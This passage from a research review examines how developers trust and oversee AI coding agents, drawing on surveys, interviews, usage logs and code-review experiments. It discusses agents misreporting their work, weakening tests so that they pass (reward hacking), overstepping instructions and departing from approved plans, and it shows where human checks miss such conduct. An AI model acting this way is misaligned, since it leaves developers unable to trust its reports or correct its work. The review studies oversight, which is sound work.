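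2. Security specialists will consider an adversary sooner than other programmers do. McIlroy and Reeds are a warning against assuming it. Researchers would also have to count false alarms, to tell skill from mere suspicion.

3. Where feedback is poor, experience will raise confidence without raising accuracy. To test this, researchers would need to ask engineers how sure they are of each diagnosis and compare their answers with known causes. Good calibration about whether code is correct would not settle the matter, because tests give quick feedback on that.

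4. Experts will do better when they can inspect logs or a model's internals. Thompson's compiler suggests that access helps only at the right level, so a full record of what the agent had in its input when it wrote a false report should help more than the source code of the harness. The clearest test would give comparable engineers the same cases with and without that record, and score both misses and false alarms.

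## What developers say in surveys about trusting AI

Surveys reach far more programmers than experiments do, but they record only what people say about themselves, and most are about whether AI output is accurate. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, runs a survey every year. Its *2025 Developer Survey* received more than 49,000 responses from 177 countries. More respondents distrusted the accuracy of AI tools (46%) than trusted it (33%).

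### Two trust figures for 2025

Of those who answered the accuracy question, 3.1% highly trusted AI tools, 29.6% somewhat trusted them, 26.1% somewhat distrusted them and 19.6% highly distrusted them. About a fifth neither trusted nor distrusted them. The two trusting answers add up to 32.7%, which rounds to the 33%. But Stack Overflow's announcement, *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025), put trust at 29%, down from 40% in previous years. News reports repeated both numbers, and ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) gives them in consecutive paragraphs.

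The 40% and 29% figures appear to count only respondents who "somewhat trust" AI's accuracy. In Stack Overflow's *2024 Developer Survey* (2024), 40.3% gave that answer, and a year later 29.6% did, which becomes 29% if the decimal is dropped. This is an inference, because the announcement gives no calculation. Another 2.7% highly trusted AI's accuracy in 2024. Trust fell by about ten percentage points whether both answers are counted (from 43% to 33%) or only "somewhat trust" (from 40% to 30%). Distrust rose from 31% to 46%, according to the press release, Stack Overflow's *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025).

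The fall in trust was probably real. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) suggests that a neutral option introduced in 2025 shifted some of the answers, but the 2024 question already had one, "neither trust nor distrust", which 26.6% of respondents chose.

### A small difference by experience

Experienced developers were the most cautious group in 2025, but only by a small margin. Among them, 2.6% highly trusted AI's accuracy and 20% highly distrusted it, compared with 3.1% and 19.6% of all respondents. The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping* reported that the divide "grows with experience" and cited experienced developers' 20% and 3% as evidence, although the figures for all respondents were almost the same.

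Comparing experienced developers with all respondents hides part of the difference, because experienced developers make up so much of the total. About 53% of respondents had been coding for more than ten years. If those are the people Stack Overflow meant by experienced, and they were as likely as others to answer the trust question, then about 3.7% of everyone else highly trusted AI and about 19% highly distrusted it. Among people still learning to code, 6.1% highly trusted AI output, more than twice the rate among experienced developers. But learners were less favourable towards AI tools in general than professionals (53% against 61%), so a person's trust in the output is a poor guide to whether she likes the tools.

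Other differences were much larger. Developers in India were the most trusting of the ten countries with the most respondents, at 56%, and developers in Germany the least, at 22%. Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* reports that in 2025, 49% of daily AI users trusted it, compared with 30% of weekly users. The same article describes a smaller survey from February 2026, with almost 900 respondents, in which 68% of early-career developers used AI at work every day, compared with 56% of experienced ones. Experienced developers may therefore be more cautious partly because they use AI less, but they may also use it less because they trust it less.

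Stack Overflow has offered two explanations for the seniors' caution. Its chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, said in an interview in McKinsey's *Building trust to scale AI* that senior developers are used to predictable code, whereas AI is probabilistic. The 2025 results page cites accountability, because people who answer for a system need somebody to check what goes into it. If accountability is the reason, senior developers who approve other people's work should be warier than equally experienced ones who work alone, whereas if they are simply used to predictable code, both groups should be wary. The published figures do not separate these groups.

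### A new question in 2026

In October 2026, Stack Overflow announced that more than 87% of respondents to its *Developer Survey 2026* had some level of trust in AI's output, "a huge increase from 31% last year". The comparison is unreliable, mainly because the company had changed the question, but also because the 31% matches neither of the figures published in 2025.

Before 2026, the survey asked how much people trusted the accuracy of AI output, on a scale from high trust to high distrust. The 2026 version dropped the word "accuracy", added AI agents, and replaced the scale with a list of circumstances in which a person might trust the output. It received 14,304 answers.

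| Answer in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or I do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow reached 87% by adding up the four answers that begin "I trust it". An engineer who expects AI code to contain mistakes and checks all of it might well have chosen "somewhat distrust" in 2025. In 2026 the closest answer is that she trusts the output when she can easily verify it, so she moves from the distrustful group to the trusting one without changing her opinion. Counting only people who trust AI for many tasks gives 22.9%, and the same answers would then have produced a headline about falling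 trust.

The survey's question about general attitudes changed less, and so did the answers to it. The share of respondents favourable towards AI tools rose from 59.7% in 2025 to 62.0% in 2026. The very favourable share rose from 22.9% to 31.6%, while the unfavourable share also rose slightly, from 20.4% to 21.5%. Attitudes may well have warmed, particularly among enthusiasts, but these changes are much smaller than a jump from 31% to 87%.

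The new question is more useful than the old one in that it asks when people trust AI. Nearly half said their trust depends on being able to check its work. The uses they reported fit this. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% of those who develop with AI used it to generate code in areas they already knew, but only 20% used it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems, where a mistake can reach customers before anyone reviews it.

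The summary of the 2026 trust answers does not break them down by experience. Stack Overflow has said it will release the full data soon. Until then, it is unclear whether the small difference by experience that the survey found in 2025 also appears in answers to the new question.

Neither year's percentages describe all programmers. Our World in Data, which republishes some of the survey's results, points out that respondents are not a random sample and that frequent visitors to Stack Overflow are more likely to see the survey. Fewer than half of the 30,903 people who responded in 2026 answered the question about trust.

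### The same reviewer, two kinds of author

A survey can avoid some of these problems by asking each person to compare AI with something familiar. For *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), Rahman, Alam and colleagues asked 239 practitioners in 31 countries matching questions about pull requests written by people and pull requests generated mainly by AI. A pull request is a proposed change to a codebase that other people review before accepting it. The researchers recruited partly from projects where coding agents were known to be active. Among the respondents, 58.2% had more than seven years of development experience, and almost half had reviewed more than 40 AI pull requests.

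| Reviewer's answer | Human author | AI author |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Low or very low initial trust | 6.7% | 40.2% |
| Tests of the risky behaviour are enough to approve | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| My own reasoning through the critical cases is enough | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| With a doubt left, I would approve and record it | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| With a doubt left, I would block approval | 19.4% | 43.9% |
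| Unclear ownership would make me stop reviewing | 14.6% | 29.3% |

Of all respondents, 64.9% initially trusted AI work less than human work, 24.3% trusted both equally and 10.9% trusted AI work more. The question about remaining doubt described a change with one part that was probably correct but that the reviewer could not verify in time. More than twice as many respondents would block such a change if it came from an AI as would if it came from a human.

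Reviewers were more likely to run or inspect the tests when AI had written the code (65.0% against 52.1%), but less likely to regard tests as sufficient reason to approve. Both habits make sense if reviewers suspect that the tests are weak. A generated test can pass while omitting the behaviour that matters or repeating a wrong assumption from the code it tests. Reviewers who work through the critical cases themselves also have some protection against reward hacking, even if they have never considered that an agent might exploit a test, because they do not depend on the tests that the agent satisfied.

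In every background group that Rahman and colleagues examined, the median respondent trusted AI work one point less than human work. Neither years of development nor years of code review made a significant difference to this gap. Reviewers who had seen more AI pull requests had a slightly smaller gap, but the association was weak and disappeared in some analyses.

### Why the two patterns are compatible

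In Stack Overflow's survey, experienced developers were slightly more distrustful of AI than others, while in Rahman and colleagues' survey experience made no detectable difference. Stack Overflow measured how much respondents trusted AI, whereas Rahman and colleagues measured how much less respondents trusted AI than they trusted people.

Suppose that, on a scale of one to five, a junior reviewer gives human work a 4 and AI work a 3, while a senior reviewer gives them a 3 and a 2. The senior trusts AI less than the junior does, as in Stack Overflow's results, but the gap between human and AI work is the same for both, as Rahman and colleagues found. This would happen if years of reviewing had made the senior warier of all code. The published analysis tested only whether experience predicted the gap, so it doesn't show whether experienced reviewers also rate human work lower.

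A simpler explanation is sample size. Stack Overflow reported a difference in high trust of about half a percentage point, or perhaps one point if the comparison group excludes experienced developers. One percentage point of the 239 people Rahman and colleagues surveyed is about two people. A survey of that size could easily miss such a small difference, so its result does not prove that experience has no effect. The respondents also differ, since Stack Overflow's include students and people who rarely use AI, whereas Rahman and colleagues recruited people who review code.

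Neither result supports the idea that senior engineers are a distinctly sceptical group. Caution about AI code is common at every level of experience.

### What people say and what they do

Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that self-reports can differ from practice and that respondents may give the answer that sounds responsible. A reviewer who says she would block an uncertain AI change may still approve one. The survey's design could add to this problem, because people who answer the same question about human and AI work can see that the researchers are interested in a difference. Some of the wording also suggested a difference. An open question asked what makes AI pull requests harder to approve, and only the AI version of another question offered "stricter scrutiny" as an answer. Still, about 30% of the 225 people who answered the open question did not describe AI work as harder to approve.

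Some of the paired answers were also worded differently. For human work, 52.6% said they sometimes relied on trusting the author's reasoning. For AI work, 15.0% chose the nearest option, which was trusting the output if the tests passed. Part of that difference may reflect the wording. This does not affect the central results, because the questions about initial trust and blocking used the same wording for human and AI authors.

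Developers who say they distrust AI may not act on that distrust. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment in which labeling code as human-written or AI-written had no detectable effect on whether 385 developers accepted it. Their own respondents were considering whole pull requests from familiar or unfamiliar contributors, so both results can be correct. Still, survey answers are better evidence of what reviewers think they should do than of what they will do.

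Reported trust also gives little evidence of whether that trust is deserved. Calibrated trust rises and falls with a system's reliability on the task at hand, so measuring it requires data on both the person's judgement and the quality of the system's work. A developer who distrusts everything an agent writes is badly calibrated if the agent is nearly always right about routine changes. None of these surveys compared respondents' trust with the accuracy of the tools they used.

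### Distrust without a suspected motive

Other developer surveys also cover correctness. In a 2025 survey by the makers of Solidity, a language for programs that run on blockchains, 45% of 1,095 developers said they distrusted AI output, close to Stack Overflow's 46%. The figure in Built In's *96 Percent of Developers Don’t Trust AI-Generated Code. What Now?* comes from a company's survey of more than 1,100 enterprise developers and counts everyone who did not *fully* trust AI code to be functionally correct. By a similar standard, about 97% of Stack Overflow's respondents in 2025 lacked full trust, since only 3.1% chose "highly trust". The two surveys may have found much the same opinion but reported it using different cutoffs.

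None of these trust questions mentions deception, hidden goals or misalignment. An engineer who thinks an agent makes careless mistakes and one who thinks it conceals failures would give the same answer, "highly distrust". Stack Overflow's 2025 question about frustrations also had no option for an agent misreporting its work or ignoring an instruction. The most popular answer, chosen by 66%, was AI solutions that are "almost right, but not quite", and other options included time spent debugging and code that is hard to understand. Respondents could add their own complaints, and 11.6% did.

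The open answers that Rahman and colleagues collected are more informative because respondents could raise whatever they liked. Of the 158 people who found AI work harder to approve, 40.5% mentioned missing knowledge of the project, 29.1% described code that looks right but is wrong, and 15.8% mentioned weak or misleading evidence, such as shallow tests and overconfident explanations. One wrote that language models "tend to be over optimistic". This reviewer noticed that an agent's reports err in the agent's favour and described that as a matter of temperament. The description would fit either reward hacking or deliberate concealment, and the reviewer's policy of trusting only the code works in both cases.

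Another respondent said that with AI code "there's no author intent to appeal to". The complaint is practical, since a reviewer can ask a colleague why they wrote something odd and usually get a reason that explains the code. But the remark also assumes that no purpose lies behind AI code. That could matter in diagnosis, because a reviewer who assumes this has little reason to look for a strategic purpose. The researchers used such comments to explain particular answers, not to estimate how common a view is, so one remark cannot show that reviewers in general think this way.

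### Asking AI experts about misalignment

Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), asking about their familiarity with AI safety concepts and their reactions to arguments about AI safety. He found that 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as avoiding being switched off. The experts fell into two camps, one viewing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Those least concerned about the risks were also the least familiar with the safety concepts.

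This is relevant to what an engineer believes before she opens a log. Someone who has never come across the idea that a system might resist interruption in order to finish its task may not think of that explanation when an agent disables a time limit. But familiarity with the term is a weak measure of whether she would. An engineer can suspect that the agent removed an obstacle without knowing what safety researchers call it, and one who knows the term may apply it too readily when a timer is only misconfigured. Concern may also lead to familiarity rather than result from it, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. And Field's respondents judged arguments about AI in general, not the behaviour of a particular agent.

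A better survey could ask working engineers about the last time an agent gave them a false account of its work, and what they thought had caused it. A list of possible causes that included deception would suggest that explanation to them, so the survey would need to collect open answers first. Those answers would show how often engineers think of concealment without prompting, and whether senior engineers do so less often than juniors. They would not show who was right, because in most of those cases nobody would know the true cause.

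## What experienced developers do with coding agents

Experienced developers mostly give coding agents small, well-specified tasks and check the results. Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) reached this conclusion in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* after observing 13 developers between August and October 2025 and surveying another 99. All were professionals with at least three years' experience, and the median was nine years for those observed and ten for those surveyed. "Vibe" in the title means accepting what the AI writes without reading it carefully.

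The observed developers brought their own tasks, such as building a login system or debugging a data pipeline, and worked on them for 45 minutes while thinking aloud. Two were only debugging. The other eleven kept control of the design, most by writing the plan themselves. Two developers had plans of more than 70 steps but never gave the agent more than six at a time, and the typical developer asked for about two steps per prompt. One developer described a new scoring feature in three numbered steps, then told the agent to do only the first.

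Some evidence suggests that developers do better with coding agents when they work in small steps. *Sharp Tools* (Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues, 2025) reports on 19 professional developers at Microsoft who used an early 2025 agent on 33 real issues in projects they had contributed to. They resolved about half, and those who worked through an issue in stages did better than those who handed it over whole. Working in stages may not explain the whole difference, since some issues were probably easier to divide up than others. The agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the success rate is a poor guide to how well current agents perform.

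In Huang and colleagues' study, developers checked the agent more closely when they were working within their own expertise. All nine who did so reviewed every change. Three others were working outside their expertise. They did not necessarily read the code, but they watched the agent's decisions and the running program, and two of them refused extra packages that the agent tried to install. The last developer wrote the code himself and used the agent to explain how the existing system worked. He remarked, "well, that's not nice" when the agent changed a file he was editing.

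These developers knew that researchers were watching, which may have made them more careful than usual. The survey respondents were probably more enthusiastic about AI than most developers, because Huang and colleagues recruited them through public AI projects and only 6% of those invited replied. The study is good evidence that skilled professionals can work this way, but weaker evidence that they usually do.

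### What they hand over, and what failures taught them

The survey respondents described in their own words which tasks suited agents. The researchers then counted how many people called each kind of task suitable or unsuitable.

| Kind of task | Suitable | Unsuitable |
|---|---|---|
| Small or simple tasks | 33 | 1 |
| Following a well-defined plan | 28 | 2 |
| Repetitive work | 26 | 0 |
| Writing tests | 19 | 2 |
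| Debugging in general | 12 | 8 |
| High-level planning and design | 13 | 23 |
| Producing code that needs no checking or changes | 5 | 23 |
| Fitting into existing or old code | 3 | 17 |
| Complex tasks | 3 | 16 |
| Business logic or specialist knowledge | 2 | 15 |
| Replacing human judgement | 0 | 12 |

Respondents raised these topics unprompted, so a low count does not mean that the others disagreed. The tasks that agents can handle have also changed since 2025 as models have improved. One respondent had already reported that tasks which needed breaking up a few months earlier no longer did.

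Some of the failures they described were simple incompetence, such as an agent writing its own version of a function that a core library already provided. Eight of the 13 observed developers also said agents might do more than asked, such as creating extra files, rewriting whole sections or installing unneeded packages. One survey respondent warned that an agent can "go off the rails" unless the instructions are specific.

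Developers usually concluded that they should write more explicit instructions, which assumes the agent overreached because the request was ambiguous. That is often correct. But a firmer instruction might also restrain an agent that overreached for some other reason, so good behavior on the next run does not confirm that ambiguity was the cause.

### Partner or tool

How developers view an agent may depend on how much they know themselves. Dong, Sampath and colleagues (2025) suggest in *From Correctness to Collaboration* that people treat an agent as a partner when they think it knows more than they do, and as a tool or junior helper when they think they know more.

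This inference is based on two sets of documents from one large technology company: 91 files of standing instructions that software engineers had written for a coding agent, and 488 prompts to a tool for building prototypes. The tool's users ranged from experienced engineers to hobbyists with hardly any coding experience. The engineers who wrote the instruction files often dictated exact steps. Users of the prototyping tool were more likely to write something like "You are an expert full-stack developer" and leave the details to the agent.

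The comparison is weak evidence for the theory because the two groups were also doing different work. A person sketching a prototype may give loose instructions because nothing depends on the result. Telling an agent that it is an expert also does not show that the user believes it. Dong and colleagues suggest that the phrase may be a workaround for people who cannot say exactly what they want.

Interviews with professionals offer better support. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them from the researchers' own company. Thirteen had been programming for at least seven years. One said that when the agent used an unfamiliar library, "I usually will have to trust the model". Another had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. After reading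 every line, they thought the code "looked legit" and added, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works."

So experienced people can shift between the two attitudes as the task changes, much as the developers in Huang and colleagues' study read less code when the work was unfamiliar. Experience will then protect an engineer best in code she knows. She will be least able to notice a false report from the agent in unfamiliar code, where she most needs its help.

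Dong and colleagues also interviewed 15 engineers, most with more than six years' experience, about how agents compare with junior developers. The engineers saw the same fault in both: rushing to carry out the literal request without considering the consequences. They regarded it as a stage that juniors grow out of, but as a technical limitation in agents. Their explanation for agents is a design-stance one in Dennett's sense, and it will often be correct. The interviews were about good engineering practice, so they do not show how the engineers would judge an agent that seemed to be hiding something.

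### From surprise to instruction file

Huang and colleagues saw each developer only once, and the other interviewers relied on what people remembered, so none of these researchers followed a developer's beliefs as they changed. The accounts still suggest a common sequence in which a developer starts with an analogy, is surprised by something, finds an explanation that covers the case, and writes a rule.

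A developer's first predictions about an agent come from the analogy she uses for it. One of Huang and colleagues' respondents thought of AI as "a smart kid that knows nothing about you", which implies that it will do well if told enough. Others used agents as a "rubber duck", a toy to which programmers explain a problem aloud until they see the answer themselves. A rubber duck needs no supervision, so that analogy doesn't prepare a developer for an agent that can delete files.

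One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that he had let an agent work unsupervised, and it made an important technical decision in one part of a project, then a conflicting one hours later. He attributed this to the agent's short-term memory and called it a hard lesson. Afterwards he wrote detailed specifications before letting the agent write any code.

That developer revised a belief, because he now expects inconsistency on any long task, including tasks he has not tried. Other responses are workarounds that need no new belief. Another developer in the same study keeps a "deny list" of things the agent must never delete. The list works equally well whether the agent would delete something because it misread an instruction or because the thing was in its way, so the developer does not have to decide which. A third has found, without learning why, that correcting an agent midway does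 not get it back on track, and so stops it, changes the prompt and starts again.

An instruction file reveals little about what its author believes. The files that Dong and colleagues collected contain many prohibitions, such as orders to leave certain things alone. An engineer may add a prohibition after a bad experience, but the rule does not show how she explained that experience. To find out, a researcher could ask her what she expects to happen if somebody removes the rule or the provider replaces the model. An engineer who has a workaround but no explanation may be unable to answer.

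Some rules also depend on the honesty or competence of the agent they are meant to control. One file required the agent to update a list of lessons learned whenever it made an error, but an agent that misses or hides an error won't update the list. Another file required the agent to run the project's tests after every change and keep working until they passed. This will usually produce better code, but an agent could also satisfy the rule by weakening a test, which would be reward hacking.

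### Checking the agent against its own account

The developer who stopped trusting the agent's memory wanted plans detailed enough for a model to "blindly follow", and he assumed the model would follow them. Dhanorkar and colleagues found this shortcut among several of their interviewees, who treated a good plan as a faithful record of what the agent went on to do. The other three shortcuts they identified were taking passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimming the output for anything odd, and trusting the agent in areas the developers did not know.

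Developers differed in how closely they checked an agent's code. One said, "I read every single line. I approve every single line." Another argued that with good enough tests, people could stop looking at the code altogether. The same developer may also check some code more closely than other code. One was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype, and another reviewed an agent's changes to established code more strictly than if a person had written them.

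The shortcuts save a lot of time and catch many honest mistakes. Their weakness is that the agent often writes, or helps write, the evidence being checked. One developer compared the agent's changes with its stated reasoning and summary, and concluded that "it did the right thing based on what it said". That comparison can expose a careless mismatch between words and code, but it is much less useful against a false summary, particularly if the developer only skims the code.

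One interviewee sent the same prompt to two different agents and felt more confident when they agreed. This is a better check, because the second agent did not write the first one's account. But if both agents run on the same model, they may share its faults.

Most of the interviewees never made a point of reading the agent's reasoning while it worked. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that the interviewees had little need to, because they gave the agent small tasks that finished quickly. That reason is weaker now that developers leave agents running for hours. One interviewee already distrusted the explanations, estimating that 10% of the time the agent was wrong about why it had done something, and said, "It is very confident, so you don't get to know." The developer was complaining about accuracy and did not suggest that the agent meant to mislead anyone.

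### Reasoning that reads like a monologue

Catalan, Dizon and colleagues (2026), in *Useful but Unwieldy*, studied how engineers use an agent's visible reasoning as an explanation. They surveyed 36 people and held short follow-up interviews with four of them. They describe all 36 as software engineers, but 10 were students. The other 26 worked at a large technology company. All four interviewees were professionals, and three had more than ten years' experience. Of the 36 respondents, 61% had between one and five years' experience, so the survey mainly covers people early in their careers.

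Each person read a sample exchange with Cline, a coding agent, including the reasoning it displayed while planning a task. The most common complaint was that the reasoning was too long. Some people did not know all the technical terms, and some found the reasoning circular because it repeated a point in different words. An engineer with more than ten years' experience described it as "the agent monologue-ing, like it's talking to itself". Others saw no reason to read it because they cared about the answer.

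One interviewee worked in DevOps, which involves deploying and running software. He had found that an agent's reasoning did not match what he would expect from someone in his job, so he asked it to explain its plan "as if you were a DevOps engineer". This is another workaround, in which he responded to the failure of his analogy by telling the agent to fit it better.

The engineers turned to the reasoning when the output was wrong. One said that it got in his way when the answer was correct but became important when the answer was wrong. They used it like a crash log, reading it only after something had failed. This works for visible errors, but it doesn't protect against a false report that looks right, because nothing prompts the engineer to check the reasoning.

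Catalan and colleagues propose that an agent should first ask about the user's background and goals, then adapt its reasoning to them. People would probably find the adapted reasoning easier to read, but it would be less like a working record and more like another message composed for the user. That could make it less useful to an engineer who is trying to find out whether an agent is misleading her, even if visible reasoning is otherwise reliable.

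### More approvals and more interruptions

Usage logs cover far more people than interviews and record actions instead of recollections. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analysed how people supervise Claude Code, the company's coding agent. At the time, the agent asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. Users could also let it run a whole session without asking, and could interrupt it at any point.

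| | Newer users | More experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the user approves everything automatically | about 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | around 9% |

A turn here runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops. "Experience" means the number of sessions with Claude Code, not years of programming, so a user with 750 sessions could be a student or a veteran programmer. The analysis covered people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day or more.

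Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change of method, from approving every step to watching for when they are needed. The Decoder was less impressed, reporting that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions fit the numbers, since the interruption rate nearly doubled but users still let about nine turns in ten run without interrupting.

If experienced users' supervision is better targeted, their extra interruptions should come when the agent is going wrong. The logs are only partial evidence on this, because the published reasons for interrupting are not broken down by experience. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, classified by an AI model, 32% supplied missing technical information or a correction. Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had enough help to carry on alone.

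The rise also has more ordinary explanations. A user who approves each action can stop the agent by refusing, but a user who has turned off approval prompts has to interrupt it, so some interruptions merely replace refusals. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. People who disliked the product will also have left long before their 750th session, so the most experienced users are not typical.

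If users are complacent, we should instead expect them to let harmful actions through. The February data cannot test this, because they do not record what users missed. A later Anthropic post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), has better evidence. It reports that users approve 97% of permission requests, but that the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them. The high approval rate alone does not prove carelessness, because nearly all the requests may be harmless, and the rejected plans show that users do not approve everything by reflex. Like the developers whom Huang and colleagues observed, they seem to save their attention for the plan.

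The company also ran an experiment in which the right answer was known. It hired 1,053 paid testers through a research firm to do coding work in a test environment, and once per session it replaced an ordinary permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among people who had seen 50 or more requests.

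That decline would be consistent with complacency, but it happened within one session, so it may reflect tiredness more than anything learned over months. The testers also had no code of their own to lose, and the post does not say how much programming experience they had. Anthropic had an interest in the result because it was arguing for replacing these prompts with an automated check, a change it made for most individual and team users in August 2026. Even so, 13.6% is low enough that more careful users could do several times better and still miss most of the dangerous commands.

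Both readings are probably right, but about different parts of the job. Users scrutinise plans and sometimes stop an agent that is clearly going wrong, but they now check individual commands less closely. This is reasonable as long as agents follow their plans, but it is poorly suited to catching an agent that presents an acceptable plan and then departs from it.

### Approvals in public repositories

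*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 11,429 reviews of coding agents' pull requests in public projects, written over about seven months in 2025 by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten such pull requests. From the earlier half of each person's reviews to the later half, the share of approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share of reviews asking for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The rest were comments without a verdict.

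In January 2025 reviewers approved agents' changes less often than human ones in the same projects (30.7% against 37.8%), but by June they approved agents' changes about ten percentage points more often, so they were not simply becoming more lenient. The agents' pull requests did not get smaller over the period either. People who reviewed the work of several agents became more approving of Copilot, Codex and Devin by similar amounts. They may have formed a view of agents in general, or all three agents may have improved together.

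Yu and colleagues favour the explanation that reviewers got used to agents and looked less closely, rather than that the agents had earned their trust. The average number of comments on particular lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in people's first reviews to 0.79 in their latest. Reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most.

This evidence is weaker than it appears. Reviewers comment when they object to something, so they will usually leave fewer comments when they approve a change than when they ask for corrections. Approvals and comments would then move in opposite directions even if reviewers read as carefully as before. The comments are also a crude measure of effort. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), which used the same data, found that half of them were 11 words or shorter and about a quarter were five or shorter.

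The median time from opening a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 hours in the earlier half to 13.5 hours in the later half, but most of that time could be waiting, so the increase does not show that reviewers spent longer on the code. Above all, Yu and colleagues had no measure of whether the agents' code was improving. If it was, approving more of it with fewer comments was the correct response.

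These records also don't show how much agent-written code people read. A reviewer can leave the same record whether they approve a change after an hour's study or after a glance. The available figures are self-reports. In an experiment that Huang and colleagues cite, 75% of experienced open-source developers said they read every line of AI-generated code, but their answers depend on what each of them counts as reading.

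Yu and colleagues suggest showing reviewers how their approval rate has changed, alongside the defects that later turned up in the code. According to Kahneman and Klein's account, this feedback should improve reviewers' judgement of code. It would not teach them to notice when an agent conceals a problem, because a defect count does not show whether the agent's report disclosed it.

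## Experiments on how well developers judge AI-written code and their own performance

Public repositories record which of an agent's changes reviewers approved, but not which ones deserved approval. Experimenters can avoid this problem by using code they already know is right or wrong. In *The Effect of Complexity and Provenance on Code Review Decisions*, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) asked 385 participants to review a set of changes and accept or reject a proposed revision that came with it, a small edit answering a reviewer's comment. Some participants saw simple code and others complex code. Each revision was either correct or incorrect, and was labeled as the work of a human or an AI.

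Participants accepted incorrect revisions significantly more often when the code was complex. Singh and colleagues found no statistically supported effect of the label on participants' decisions, and no good evidence that the label mattered more when the code was complex.

Reviewers might accept more incorrect revisions because they are worse at telling them from correct ones, or because they have become more willing to accept any revision. The finding about incorrect revisions alone doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, reviewers were most likely to accept incorrect revisions when the code was hardest to follow.

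### Distrust in surveys and decisions in experiments

The result for the label seems to contradict the survey of 239 practitioners, who were much more willing to block a doubtful change if an AI had written it.

An experiment of this size could miss a modest effect. If about half the participants saw each label, a simple comparison of acceptance rates would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points. But the experiment would probably have detected a gap as large as the survey's, which was more than 24 points.

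This may be partly because the survey described a harder case. A reviewer who cannot verify part of a pull request has to rely on her opinion of the author, whereas Singh and colleagues' participants saw one small edit and could judge the code itself. Each participant also saw only one label, while the survey's paired questions invited respondents to compare.

A label can also change how people review code without changing what they decide. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a laboratory study by Tang and colleagues in which participants searched and verified more, and had a higher mental workload, when they knew that a machine had written the code. The study used short fragments of code, so the effect may be different in a large change. A developer can truthfully say that she distrusts AI code, check it harder, and still accept it as often as other code because she finds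 nothing wrong. If the AI label made participants in Singh and colleagues' study check harder, the extra checking did not measurably reduce the number of bad revisions they accepted.

### Students switched and professionals did not

One experiment did find an effect of the label, but only among students. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) showed participants four real security flaws, each with two candidate patches. Participants chose the better patch and explained why. The researchers then told them that a human had written one of the patches and an AI the other, and let them change their minds. In fact, language models had written all the patches. The analysis covers 79 master's students and 14 professionals, who made four choices each.

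| What participants heard about the patch they had chosen | Students who then switched | Professionals who then switched |
|---|---|---|
| A human wrote it | 10 of 158 choices (6.3%) | 2 of 28 choices (7.1%) |
| An AI wrote it | 30 of 158 choices (19.0%) | 2 of 28 choices (7.1%) |

Students abandoned the code they had chosen three times as often when they believed an AI had written it. The code had not changed, so they were reacting to the label. The procedure may have encouraged this, because the researchers told students who had supposedly written the code and then immediately let them choose again, which suggests that authorship should matter. In contrast, Singh and colleagues' participants knew the supposed author before they made any decisions.

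Fourteen professionals are too few to show that experience removes the bias. If professionals really switch away from AI patches 19% of the time, as the students did, and each choice is independent of the others, there is still about an 8% chance that they would switch two times or fewer in 28 choices. The groups also differed in location as well as experience, since two of the professionals' three companies were in countries where none of the students were studying.

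Professionals mentioned security in 27% of their explanations, while students mentioned it in 49%. Professionals cited good coding practices, such as sensible variable names, in 14% of explanations and students in only 3%. Iannone and colleagues suggest that the professionals took the security of the patches for granted, because the instructions said that every patch compiled and passed the relevant tests, and then chose between the patches on quality.

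That is an efficient way to review code if the assurance is sound. But a coding agent often reports for itself that the tests pass, and it may also have written the tests. If the researchers' explanation is right, experienced reviewers may be more likely than students to accept such a report and move on to style. A simpler possible explanation for the difference is that some of the professionals saw at once that both patches worked. Ten of the 14 reported the highest level of experience with both Java and security flaws.

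### Expertise and the adoption of JavaScript

A larger experiment measured expertise directly and found that it made no significant difference to how much AI code people used. In *Do comments and expertise still matter?*, Li, Treude and Turel (2026) gave 173 programmers a short JavaScript problem, such as checking whether a tree of numbers is correctly ordered. The programmers worked alone for up to ten minutes, then saw a solution by ChatGPT and could use all, part or none of it in their final answer. Half the solutions had explanatory comments, and each participant saw only one version.

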